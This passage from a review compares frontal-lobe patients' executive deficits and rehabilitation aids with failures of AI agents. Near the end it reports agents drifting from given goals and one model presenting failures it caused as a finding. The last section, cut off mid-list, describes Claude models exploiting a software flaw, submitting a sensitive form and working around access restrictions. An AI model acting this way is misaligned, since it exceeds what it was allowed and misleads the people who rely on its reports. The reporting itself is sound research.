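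Roca and colleagues (2010) reasoned that if executive abilities are separate, and injuries in different places damage different ones, patients should do better than their healthy matches on the abilities they have kept. But suppose a patient starts with 60 points in each of two abilities and the injury takes 10 from each. The patient now has 50 in each, for a total of 100, and does exactly as well as the healthy matches on both, as would also happen if there were only one ability. Injuries that tend to damage several frontal areas at once could therefore make separate abilities look like one.

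Deficits that remain after correcting for fluid intelligence are also open to doubt. Every test of fluid intelligence has some error, so the correction removes only part of the difference that it should. Some of the remaining deficit on the Hotel task could therefore still be lost fluid intelligence. But Roca, Manes and colleagues found that Hotel scores were barely related to general ability (the correlation within groups was 0.08), so lost fluid intelligence is a poor explanation for the whole deficit.

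The choice of score matters as well. Roca and colleagues counted every error in card sorting, while Milner's claim about frontal patients concerned only errors in which the person keeps using a rule that no longer applies. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* makes this objection but cites evidence that these errors are also related to fluid intelligence and visual ability, so counting only them might not have changed the result.

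### Deficits that remain in the classic tests

Not everyone finds that fluid intelligence explains the classic executive deficits. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, compared 39 frontal patients with 46 healthy people. On a verbal fluency test, the patients listed an average of 31 words beginning with F, A or S, and the healthy people listed 50. Some participants also took the Stroop test, in which they had to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as saying "blue" when "red" is printed in blue ink. The patients took 154 seconds to complete 112 words, and the healthy people took 125.

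Both deficits remained after a correction for fluid intelligence. Patients with left frontal damage also did worse than those with right frontal damage on both tests, although the two groups had similar fluid intelligence. A single general ability cannot easily explain such a large difference between them.

For verbal fluency, this contradicts the 2010 result, possibly because Chan and colleagues measured fluid intelligence with 12 untimed puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Their patients did only slightly worse on these than the healthy people, so correcting for fluid intelligence could have little effect. The patients were also worse at naming things, so some of their trouble with fluency may have been trouble with language. That would fit Woolgar and colleagues' finding that damage to the language regions predicts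 poor fluency even after a correction for fluid intelligence. Neither explanation accounts as easily for the Stroop result.

Lower fluid intelligence may also contribute to some memory problems. Chan's frontal patients recalled fewer words from lists than healthy people did. Fluid intelligence best predicted how many words a patient recalled, but it did not predict how well patients recognised things they had seen before. H.M., however, had amnesia with no loss of IQ.

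### The right frontal lobe

Lisa Cipolotti, one of Chan's co-authors, has led much larger work on where fluid intelligence depends on the brain. Cipolotti and colleagues compared 165 healthy people with 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain, 146 of them in the frontal lobes. These are the average scores on the 12 Raven's puzzles:

| Group | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.7 |
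| Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.1 |
| Patients with left frontal damage | 7.7 |
| Patients with right frontal damage | 6.5 |

After adjustment for age and reading score, only the frontal patients did reliably worse than healthy people, and those with damage on the right did worse than those with damage on the left. This supports Duncan's claim that frontal damage reduces fluid intelligence. The results do not support his account of fluid intelligence as dependent on the multiple-demand network, because patients whose injuries reached that network did no worse than the others, and the share of the injury inside it did not predict their scores.

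This evidence against the network has gaps. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network, which left only 23 for comparison. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the share of each injury that lay inside the network, whereas Woolgar's group measured the volume of damage. Measuring by share gives a small injury wholly inside the network more weight than a large one half inside it. And when Cipolotti and colleagues examined each part of the network separately, damage to one part in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores.

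Cipolotti and colleagues have stronger evidence about the parietal lobes. Woolgar's group had found a close relationship between network damage and lost fluid intelligence in nine parietal patients (a correlation of magnitude 0.65), but Cipolotti's group found almost none (0.06) in a larger sample. Both teams find that frontal damage matters, but the contribution of the parietal part of the network is now in doubt.

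Fluid intelligence may not be a single ability either. In an earlier, smaller study by Cipolotti's group, only right frontal damage lowered scores on Raven's puzzles, and only left frontal damage lowered scores on a verbal reasoning test. The right frontal patients fell furthest behind the left frontal patients on three puzzles that involve seeing how a pattern progresses. The difference was smaller on puzzles that involve adding or subtracting shapes. If visual and verbal fluid intelligence are separate, matching people on visual puzzles would not correct for a loss of verbal reasoning. This might partly explain why Chan's left frontal patients still did badly on two tests that use words.

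### Three lifelike tests

Both sides of this debate accept that lifelike tasks like the Hotel task reveal problems that fluid intelligence does not explain. These tasks might measure a separate executive component, perhaps goal maintenance. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, including Duncan and Roca, examined this possibility in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (2022).

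They tested 32 patients and 30 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients had damage in various parts of the cortex, mostly from tumours and strokes, and in 14 of them it was confined to the frontal lobes. Everyone took the Culture Fair and three other tests, although four patients were too tired to do the last of them:

- In a shorter *Hotel task*, people had nine minutes to divide equally between three sorting jobs.
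- In *Situations*, they read 12 short stories and chose the best answer to questions about each. In one story, a woman called Gabrielle has spent too much on a bracelet for her sister and cannot pay her bills. She could pawn her jewellery, rob a bank or work out which bills can wait, which is the best answer.
- In *Switch Time*, they judged either whether a pictured object would fit in a shoebox or whether adding an "a" would complete a word. The corners of a small blue square indicated which judgement to make, and changed after 4, 6 or 12 turns.

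The researchers designed Switch Time to test a common explanation for failure on the Hotel task: people become so absorbed in one job that they forget the others. If absorption is the problem, patients should find it especially hard to switch after a long run of the same judgement, so the researchers compared switches after 12 turns with switches after four.

| Measure | Patients | Healthy people | Reliable difference after correcting for fluid intelligence? |
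|---|---|---|---|
| Culture Fair IQ | 96 | 107 | Used for the correction |
| Hotel task: total deviation from the ideal times | 335 seconds | 158 seconds | Yes |
| Situations: wrong answers | 17% | 12% | Yes |
| Situations: time to give a correct answer | 10.5 seconds | 7.0 seconds | Yes |
| Switch Time: extra errors after a long run | 8 percentage points | 2 percentage points | No, nor before it |
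| Switch Time: extra delay after a long run | 0.66 seconds | 0.00 seconds | Yes |

The Hotel score counts each misspent second twice, because extra time on one job is taken from another. The patients misspent almost three of their nine minutes, and the healthy people about one minute twenty seconds. The results were similar for the 14 patients with purely frontal damage, except that fluid intelligence could explain their extra errors in Situations.

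Smith and colleagues then looked for damage that might explain these deficits. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted low fluid intelligence, even after they left out nine patients who had also been in Woolgar's study, but it did not reliably predict performance on any of the lifelike tests. They had also suspected the default mode network, regions that are often more active when people rest, let their minds wander or imagine a scene. Damage there had almost no relationship with the lifelike scores. The six patients who did worst for their level of fluid intelligence had injuries scattered around the brain. The four worst frontal patients did not share the damage near the front that Roca's group had linked to the Hotel task.

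The patients' problems on the three tests were also only weakly related to one another. The researchers correlated every pair of the five scores, separately for patients and healthy people. Only one of the 20 correlations was statistically significant, which is what chance alone would typically produce. The results gave especially little support to the absorption theory, because the correlation between patients' deviations on the Hotel task and their extra delay after a long run was −0.01.

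### Many places to fail

Smith and colleagues conclude that lifelike tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they combine so many processes, "bringing many opportunities for processing to be disturbed". A person doing the Hotel task has to understand the instructions, read and sort papers, keep track of the time, remember the other jobs and decide to leave one unfinished. Damage to any of these abilities could impair performance, and a weak one can interfere with the others. Answering questions about Gabrielle's bills requires a different mix of abilities, so a patient may fail one test and pass the other. On this account, there need not be a separate ability for managing complex behaviour.

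The weak correlations between tests are the best evidence for several abilities, because a shared component should have made patients who failed one test likely to fail the others. But the study had only 32 patients. Damage to the multiple-demand network correlated at 0.23 to 0.28 with poor scores on the Hotel task and Situations, not far below the 0.30 that Woolgar's group found for fluid intelligence. Their correlation was statistically reliable in 80 patients but would not have been in 32. The network may therefore contribute more to lifelike tasks than the study could detect. Unreliable scores could also have hidden a relationship between the tests, although averaging two attempts at the Hotel task did not reveal one.

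The correlation of −0.01 is weaker evidence against the absorption theory than it looks. In Switch Time, a change in the blue square signalled when to switch, though it was easy to miss. The Hotel task has no such cue, so people have to think of the other jobs unprompted. Shallice and Burgess thought their patients had trouble with this kind of delayed intention, which Smith's three tests did not isolate.

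Smith's conclusion is therefore persuasive about what a bad score on the Hotel task means, but less persuasive about whether a separate component exists. It argues against the common practice of subtracting fluid intelligence from a lifelike test score and calling the remainder "executive function" or "goal maintenance", because the remainder may reflect slow reading in one patient and a poor sense of time in another. But an average across patients with scattered injuries cannot show that no patient has lost the ability to return to a goal unprompted. Evidence for that loss has to come from patients who can do every other part of a task, or from comparisons that change only one demand. Volle's comparison of visible and timed cues came close to changing only one demand, but it could not rule out poor time estimation.

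## Can notes, alarms and other people replace a lost ability?

Researchers can test which ability a patient lacks by supplying it from outside and seeing whether the patient can then do the task. If a reminder is enough to get someone through a list of errands, that person could presumably already do each errand but didn't think of it at the right time. Such aids matter even more to patients, because practice alone seldom restores a lost ability.

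*Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) reports little evidence that drills strengthen a damaged memory, as therapists once hoped they would. In one study it describes, people with poor memories who practised memory tasks and games felt that their memory had improved, but they scored about the same on memory tests as people who had no training. Computer programs that adapt to the patient look more promising, although the gains show up mostly on tests and less in daily life. Much rehabilitation therefore tries to work around the loss.

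### J.C.'s diaries and alarms

J.C. was 20 when a weakened artery burst in his brain and left him with amnesia. When he entered rehabilitation, his clinicians heard that he could not remember anything from one minute to the next. Ten years later he was living independently with the help of a system of diaries, notes and alarms, which he was still refining. *Coping with Amnesia* (1997), which J.C. wrote with the psychologist Barbara Wilson and a colleague, traces how he developed the system over that decade.

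J.C.'s improvements to his aids over ten years are as impressive as the system itself, because people with amnesia find it hard to build on past attempts, as M.S. found with the Tower of Hanoi. J.C. had to notice when an aid failed and make a change that would last after he had forgotten the failure, such as a new diary entry or alarm. He still needed enough reasoning and persistence to keep making these changes. He is unlikely to be typical, since Wilson wrote about him because he had succeeded.

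*Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory* describes a more modest system, for a young woman with very severe amnesia after a prolonged seizure. She carried a datebook, and her watch sounded every hour to remind her to check the datebook. Her daily functioning improved, and over time she began to use the techniques in new situations on her own.

The hourly alarm is needed because someone who forgets appointments can also forget to check a diary. But the alarm helps only if the person has learned to open the diary when it sounds. People with amnesia can often learn this kind of response through repetition, just as they can learn to operate a computer. The aid therefore replaces one kind of memory by relying on another that the injury spared.

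### A pager for 143 people

A pager requires less of its owner than a diary, because it sounds at the right time and shows what to do. Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2001), in *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system*, tested a reminder service called NeuroPage on 143 people aged 8 to 83. All had trouble with memory, planning, attention or organisation, usually after a head injury or stroke.

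The researchers first spent two weeks recording how well each person managed everyday activities, such as taking medicine and keeping appointments. Some people then had a pager for seven weeks and gave it back, while others waited seven weeks before getting one. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's results with and without the pager, and see from the waiting group how much people might improve with time alone.

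More than 80% of those who completed the trial did significantly better with the pager than at the start. The figure excludes people who dropped out, who may have found the pager least useful. Dropout is a problem for such trials. *AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023), a later pilot trial of phone apps, assigned 29 people to one of two reminder apps, but only 21 came to the session where they would learn to use it.

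Most of the people who improved with NeuroPage were still doing better seven weeks after returning the pager, which suggests that it had done more than substitute for a missing memory. Weeks of prompts at the same hour had probably turned some activities, such as taking a morning tablet, into habits. A single event such as a dental appointment cannot become a habit, so people probably still needed reminders for events outside their routine.

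The trial shows that reminders help many people with brain injuries, but it does not show which ability the reminders replace. A message such as "take your tablets" supplies both what to do and when to do it, so it could help someone who has forgotten about the tablets or someone who knows about them but would not have thought of them at the right time.

### A tone with no message

Researchers can separate these possibilities by interrupting patients without reminding them of anything specific. Tom Manly and others did this in *Rehabilitation of executive function* (2002), using the Hotel task, which involves five jobs. Ten people with brain injuries did the task with and without occasional tones. The tones carried no information about the jobs, but the patients knew the tones were a cue to think about their overall goal.

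Without the tones, the patients did worse than healthy people of similar age and IQ, often because they stayed too long on one job. With the tones, they did significantly better, and on important measures they no longer differed reliably from the healthy group. The tones carried no information about what the jobs were or what the instructions meant, so the patients must have kept that knowledge but failed to use it, as the idea of goal neglect predicts.

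The versions of the task with and without tones differed in only one demand, but ten patients are too few to show that the tones made performance normal. The tones may also have prompted people to check the clock, so without them the patients may have lost track of the time, as in Volle's study, rather than the goal.

The method may also work outside the laboratory. *The efficacy of prospective memory rehabilitation plus metacognitive skills training* cites a study in which 20 people with brain injuries received text messages that reminded them to monitor what they were doing but did not name any task. They did better on days with messages than on days without.

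Some frontal patients need help stopping actions as well as starting them. *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits* (Fish, Manly and Wilson, 2008) describes R.P., a woman with damage to both frontal lobes who had difficulty acting on her intentions. Her therapists gave her a pager to prompt regular activities and a checklist to curb a routine she kept repeating.

### Teaching people to interrupt themselves

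If a tone can bring people back to a goal, they might learn to return to it without one. Ian Robertson designed Goal Management Training for this purpose, drawing on Duncan's theory of goal neglect. Trainees learn to stop what they are doing, define the main task, list its steps, learn the steps, and check whether they are doing what they planned. If not, they start again from the first stage. They choose a catchphrase such as "Wait a minute!" to help them stop.

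Levine, Robertson and colleagues (2000), in *Rehabilitation of executive functioning*, tested a one-hour version on 30 people who had had head injuries three to four years earlier. They randomly assigned half to this training and half to an hour of motor skills, such as tracing a star in a mirror. Before and after the session, everyone did three paper tasks:

- In *proofreading*, they marked words in a text according to three rules that they had to remember.
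- In *grouping*, they marked people on a list according to age and sex.
- In *room layout*, they answered questions about a seating plan.

The second proofreading test seems to have been harder than the first. The motor-skills group made more errors on it, while the goal-training group made about as many as before. Both groups improved by a similar amount on room layout. On grouping, the goal-training group's median number of errors fell from six to zero, while the motor-skills group did not improve. The grouping result is the most informative because grouping was the only one of the three tasks that was not part of the training.

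Even so, doing well on paper exercises for an hour is far from keeping daily life in order. The researchers tested people on the day of the training and did not expect the effects to last. They had not selected people who were disorganised at home, and early brain scans had shown frontal damage in fewer than a third of them. The trial therefore shows more about head injury in general than about frontal patients.

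Levine and colleagues then gave a longer version to K.F., a 35-year-old woman who had trouble cooking after a brain infection. She is not the K.F. whose short-term memory Warrington studied. Before training, she averaged 19 errors or other unhelpful actions each time a trainer watched her cook. Nearly half of these were repeated checks of the recipe. Her training included writing recipes out as checklists, which she kept in a plastic wallet and ticked off with a washable pen.

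K.F. had fewer problems after the training, and the trainer still saw the improvement six months later. In her diary, she reported difficulties with eight of ten recipes before training, three of ten just after it and one of ten three months later. She used a checklist or told herself to "stop and think" for 14 of the 20 recipes she tried after training, and had trouble with one of those 14 and three of the other six. No independent observer rated her cooking, and she may also have been recovering naturally, since she had fallen ill only seven months before the study began.

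Her results on the paper tasks were more mixed. Three months after training, she made 36 errors on the grouping task because she failed to apply one of its rules. The training had helped her cook, but she could still leave out a requirement of a task.

Longer courses may do more. Levine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which von Cramon and others taught a problem-solving course with five similar stages in 25 sessions over six weeks. People who took it improved more than people who had memory training, both on tests and in ratings of everyday behaviour. But when a pathologist with a severe brain injury had problem-solving training at work, he became more accurate at diagnosis and no better at anything else. People with such injuries often seem to need to practise a strategy in the setting where they will use it.

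### What the user still has to do

A diary is useful only if its owner writes things down, remembers to look at it, trusts what it contains and acts on it. Most of these steps depend on goal maintenance, so a memory aid can fail for reasons that have little to do with memory. In *Who makes good use of memory aids?*, Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2003) interviewed 101 people with memory problems after brain injury, along with their carers. A measure of attention was among the best predictors of whether someone used aids, together with age, time since the injury and the number of aids used before it.

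People who used more aids also tended to be more independent. This does not show that the aids made them more independent, because someone with good attention may find it easier both to keep a diary and to live alone.

A habit can sometimes provide the cue that a diary lacks. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke*, a 2025 review, recommends plans of the form "when I brush my teeth in the morning, then I will take my medications". Such a plan would suit someone who still has a regular routine, but it doesn't help with an errand that could fall at any time of day.

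Patients also have to accept the aid. The man in *Google Calendar* rejected other memory aids because he thought they might make him look disabled, so his clinicians tried an online calendar and a mobile phone, which anyone might use. People who don't believe they have a problem are harder to help, and Levine and colleagues expect them to gain the least from Goal Management Training. In one small comparison of people with head injuries, ten who learned to use a notebook by reflecting on their own thinking came to use it more regularly than ten who learned by repetition. Repetition may still be better for someone whose amnesia is so severe that they would forget the reflection.

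A reminder can be wrong even when someone hears, trusts and follows it. A pager will still prompt its owner to buy milk after a neighbour has brought some. Someone who reasons well can ignore the message on seeing the full bottle, but may have no way of knowing that a reminder about lunch is wrong because a friend has cancelled. Outdated notes cause the same problem, and can do so for an AI agent that works from its own files. A pager might have got E.V.R. to work on time, but it could not have helped him judge the building venture that cost him his savings.

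Another person can supply some of this judgement. *Implementing neuropsychological rehabilitation following severe traumatic brain injury* describes F.S., whose therapists set up reminders on his iPad. The standard alerts were too quiet, so they switched to an app with louder ones. Later his partner helped to add reminders for medication and other things. A helper can notice that an alarm is too quiet, choose what belongs in the calendar and delete what is out of date. When such an arrangement works, it shows what the two people can do together, but the patient might still be unable to run it alone.

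### Amnesia with and without frontal damage

If using a diary depends on goal maintenance, people with both amnesia and frontal damage should benefit from it much less than people with amnesia alone. Levine and colleagues expect something similar for their training. In their clinical judgement, which they did not test, people with severe amnesia are unlikely to absorb its stages, but those whose executive functions are fairly well preserved may benefit if someone or something prompts them at each stage.

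The NeuroPage results cannot test it either, because the 80% figure covers people with memory problems, planning problems or both. The distinction seems to matter, because J.C. could keep improving his own system, whereas R.P. needed a pager to act on intentions she already had. A person with both problems might not open the diary, and might not remember any goal when a tone sounded without a message. The most suitable aid would then be a specific message, from a device or another person, when it is time to act.

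A trial could test this by giving people with amnesia, some with frontal damage and some without, a diary in some weeks and a pager in other weeks. If the reasoning is right, the two groups' results should differ considerably with the diary and much less with the pager. Some patients with frontal damage might fail with both. *Rehabilitation of frontal lobe functions* treats the energy to start and sustain an activity as a separate function, and an apathetic patient who has lost it may read and understand the message but not act on it.

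## Do AI agents fail in the ways frontal patients do?

Language models can write fluently about almost any job, but the agents built on them have often failed at jobs that take many steps. Some researchers think this resembles frontal damage. In *Beyond Scaling*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe people with prefrontal injuries who keep their language and knowledge but fail at planning and at carrying out goals. They write that these patients "retain the capacity to know, but lose the capacity to do", and they think leading language models are in the same state.

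On this view, training on huge amounts of text has built something like the back of the cortex, which stores knowledge and recognises patterns, but agents lack an artificial prefrontal cortex to break goals into parts, manage memory and choose tools. Tian and colleagues want engineers to build one into the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, notes, reminders and instructions. They do not expect more of the same training to produce one.

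The mathematician David Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, also writes that language models are "missing the frontal brain lobe", but he means that they wait for requests and do not act on their own. That is closer to the apathetic patients, who start almost nothing. One of his examples of agents that do act is more like E.V.R.'s building venture. The agent ran an office vending machine, and an employee asked it for a cube of tungsten as a joke. It assumed that many people wanted such cubes, bought a stock and ran out of money.

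So the comparison, like the label "frontal patient", lumps together quite different problems. Tian and colleagues also overstate the patients' deficits when they write that such patients "categorically fail" at planning with several steps. Owen's frontal patients solved the Tower of London, though in more moves than healthy people, and E.V.R. passed his executive tests.

### A part that was never there

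Neuropsychologists infer how the mind works from the effects of brain damage by assuming that the patient once had a normal mind and that the undamaged parts still work much as before. Neither assumption makes sense for a language model, because it never had the part that is missing.

Models also acquire their abilities in a different order than people do. Mumford notes that children start making simple plans at about five and reach an adult level in adolescence, after years of moving about, handling things and playing with others. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same difference in terms of evolution. Brains evolved to control bodies, and they make predictions because this improves control. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then turn its predictions into actions. People wrote much of that text while solving problems, so before a model has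 done anything itself, it can learn how they break up a task and correct mistakes.

Jon, whose hippocampi were damaged early in life, may be a better comparison for an AI model than someone injured as an adult, because he seems to imagine scenes by a method of his own. A model might also plan in a way that no healthy brain does, and it might fail for reasons that don't apply to any patient.

It is also unclear where in an agent the damage would be. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that the scaffold often determines when the agent stops, when it retries and what it saves, and that small changes to the scaffold can make the same model reliable or erratic. An agent's failure to finish a job may therefore be a fault in the model, in the scaffold or in how they exchange information.

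### A damaged network without modules

Artificial networks can show a double dissociation without having a separate part for each ability. David Plaut demonstrated this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) with a small network that he and Tim Shallice had built to read words by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete and half were abstract.

One set of the network's connections led from a word's letters to the features of its meaning. A second set, the clean-up connections, adjusted those features until they matched the meaning of a word the network knew. Damage to the first set impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up connections had the opposite effect. Researchers who saw the same results in two patients might well have concluded that different parts of the brain read concrete and abstract words.

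The network had no such parts, since it used both sets of connections for every word. But Plaut and Shallice had given concrete words more features than abstract ones. Those extra features supported one another during clean-up, so concrete words came to depend heavily on clean-up. Clean-up helped less with abstract words, so those needed a more accurate first pass.

Plaut also damaged the same set of connections to the same degree many times, removing a random selection each time. The effects varied from one simulated patient to the next, so a single striking case could misrepresent what that kind of damage usually does.

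Chater and Ganis made a similar point with their circuit of seven logic gates, but Plaut's network had learned its task, as language models do. Suppose one agent plans well but drifts from its goals, while another plans badly but sticks to them. Knowing this would help people predict what each agent will do, but it would not show that the underlying models have separate components for planning and for keeping to goals.

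### Predicting errors from a known gap

Tian and colleagues infer that a part is missing based on the same failures its absence is supposed to explain. A stricter test would start with something a model certainly lacks and predict which human errors the model will fail to reproduce. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, did this for aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage.

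According to a leading theory, people name a picture in two stages, first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. Yang and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures but has no stage for assembling sounds because its output is written fragments of words. They predicted that a damaged LLaVA would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients do, but would not make the patients' errors of sound.

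The researchers damaged the model by adding random noise to the strengths of its connections. They varied which of its 40 layers they damaged, how much of that layer they damaged, and how strong the noise was, and collected about 37 million attempts at naming pictures. They compared these with the responses of 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke and had named the same 175 pictures. For each type of response, they correlated how often the patients gave it to each picture with how often the model did.

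| Type of response | Example for a picture of a cat | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | Match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "spoon" | Match | 0.44 |
| Word related in meaning and sound | "rat" | Match | 0.41 |
| Word related in meaning | "dog" | Match | 0.32 |
| No response | – | Left open | 0.42 |
| Invented word that sounds similar | "cag" | Left open | 0.35 |
| Word related in sound | "mat" | No match | 0.11 |
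| Invented word that sounds different | "florp" | No match | 0.08 |

All six firm predictions were correct, and the two lowest correlations were not statistically significant. Words related only in sound were more than twice as common as words related only in meaning, so rarity does not explain those low correlations.

However, the separation is less clean than this suggests. Invented words that sound like the target are also errors of sound, yet they matched. When Yang and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the correlation for words like "mat" peaked at 0.27. The model also differed from the patients on individual pictures. Excluding failures to respond, its most common error on a picture was never the same as theirs.

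Still, this is a much better basis for comparing models with patients than a general resemblance. It is hard to apply to agency because nobody can point to a missing planning stage in a language model as they can point to LLaVA's missing sounds. But researchers do know exactly what is in a scaffold, and they can add or remove one piece at a time.

### Planning after the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, used the Tower of Hanoi to test whether language models can plan. It reported that models trained to reason at length could solve the puzzle with a few discs but failed completely with more. They failed at about the same point even when the instructions included a method that always works, so they appeared to know what to do but fail to do it.

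Alex Lawsen replied that the models had reached their output limits, because they had to write out every move and the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes at least 32,767. When he asked models for a short program that would print those moves, they could write one. The failures were therefore poor evidence about the models' ability to plan, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

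OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore to find out the goal and how to reach it. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says the model was more efficient than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels. Owen's frontal patients stood out for needing extra moves, so by that measure GPT-6 Astra has the opposite of a frontal deficit.

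Longer games show a similar change. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

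"Failed planning" therefore describes the best models of late 2026 poorly, at least on tasks with a definite goal and frequent feedback. The results also suggest that executive control doesn't have to come from the scaffold. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra came from heavy investment in training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A scaffold still has to connect the model to a game, but better training seems to have improved the planning.

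Agents have more room to improve on everyday computer work. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The score does not distinguish failures caused by bad plans from failures to carry out good ones.

### Leaving a declared plan

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) separated planning from execution in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary loop of choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The plan stayed in the text the model could read, much as the patients in Shallice and Burgess's study had the rules on a card.

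A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions between steps.

| Task | Runs that kept to the plan, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Household jobs in a simulated home | 22–27% |
| Recorded tasks on real websites | 28–45% |
| Fixing faults in software | 12–25% |
| Tasks on working copies of websites | 42–68% |

In the simulated home, agents followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

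Longer plans have more steps that can fail, which explains some of this decline. An agent with a constant 82% chance of carrying out each step would complete 37% of five-step plans and 25% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek's results are close to this, falling from 37% to 21%. Gemma's fell from 50% to 5%, which is much too steep for a constant chance of error. Gemma may have lost track of longer plans, or it may have written longer plans for harder jobs.

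The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's judgments matched each other.

Leaving a plan is not always a mistake, either. An agent that expects a mug in the cupboard and finds it on the table should skip the step of opening the cupboard. To find out whether plan-keeping mattered, Oota and colleagues compared the ordinary loop with scaffolds that enforced a plan. These are DeepSeek's results on the household jobs:

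| How the agent worked | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44% |
| Plan in view but not enforced | 48% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 56% |
| Plan enforced one step at a time and revised when necessary | 63% |
| Job divided into smaller goals for separate workers | 84% |
| Several plans tried, and the best attempt kept | 92% |

A plan that the agent could read but ignore hardly helped. Enforcing a fixed plan helped somewhat, but the largest gains came from scaffolds that also divided the job or allowed several attempts, so the rise from 48% to 92% can't all be credited to better goal maintenance. On software faults, the best scaffold raised DeepSeek's success rate only from 36% to 44%.

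Another model's ratings of the agents' plans were barely related to whether the agents succeeded. This resembles the pattern in Gouveia's left frontal patients, who seemed to have more trouble following a plan than devising one. But those patients broke rules that the examiner had set, whereas the agents mostly departed from their own guesses about a place they had not yet explored, as a healthy person might.

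### Drifting from a goal

In goal drift, an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. This differs from abandoning a step, which an agent may do while still pursuing the right goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for goal drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then exposing them to pressure towards competing goals.

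The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted from their goals to some extent. As the record of a run grew longer, they became more likely to repeat patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Those models mostly kept to their goals under pressure, but many drifted when the researchers started them partway through a run in which a weaker agent had already drifted. They continued in the weaker agent's direction, though they probably would not have gone that way on their own.

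This is most like capture by the surroundings, among the failures seen in frontal patients. The engineer who studied the paintings on an apartment wall after hearing the word "museum" was also taking his cue from what was around him. An agent's surroundings include the record of its own or another agent's past actions. The likeness is only in behaviour, and the agent's behaviour has an ordinary explanation, since models learn to continue text in a way that fits what came before.

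The experiments give little reason to think that agents drift in the way Shallice and Burgess's patients neglected their errands, because the trading agents were under pressure to pursue another goal, while the patients lacked a reminder.

### Work without a right answer

E.V.R. and P.F., the architect who could not produce a design, struggled most with work that has no single correct answer. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested agents on this kind of work from its own office. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

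*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

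GPT-6 Astra made a more revealing mistake when it ran a small experiment on other models. It set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. The plan was workable, and the agent carried it through to a written result, but it did not check whether the result made sense.

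Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

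The 17-point gap resembles Roca's finding that frontal patients did worse on the Hotel task than healthy people of equal fluid intelligence. In both cases, equal scores on standard tests did not mean equal performance on lifelike work. But Epoch compared only two models on a small number of tasks. And, as Smith and colleagues argued about patients, a low score on lifelike work does not identify a missing component.

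The agents also failed differently from P.F., who got stuck in analysis. They produced something quickly and stopped too soon, probably partly because it is easier to train models on work that a computer can mark, and nobody has an automatic test for whether a chart is too cluttered. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observes that the best models' weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

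### Keeping the task and breaking the rule

Some recent failures came from agents that held on to a task too firmly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models should not have taken:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
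- They worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
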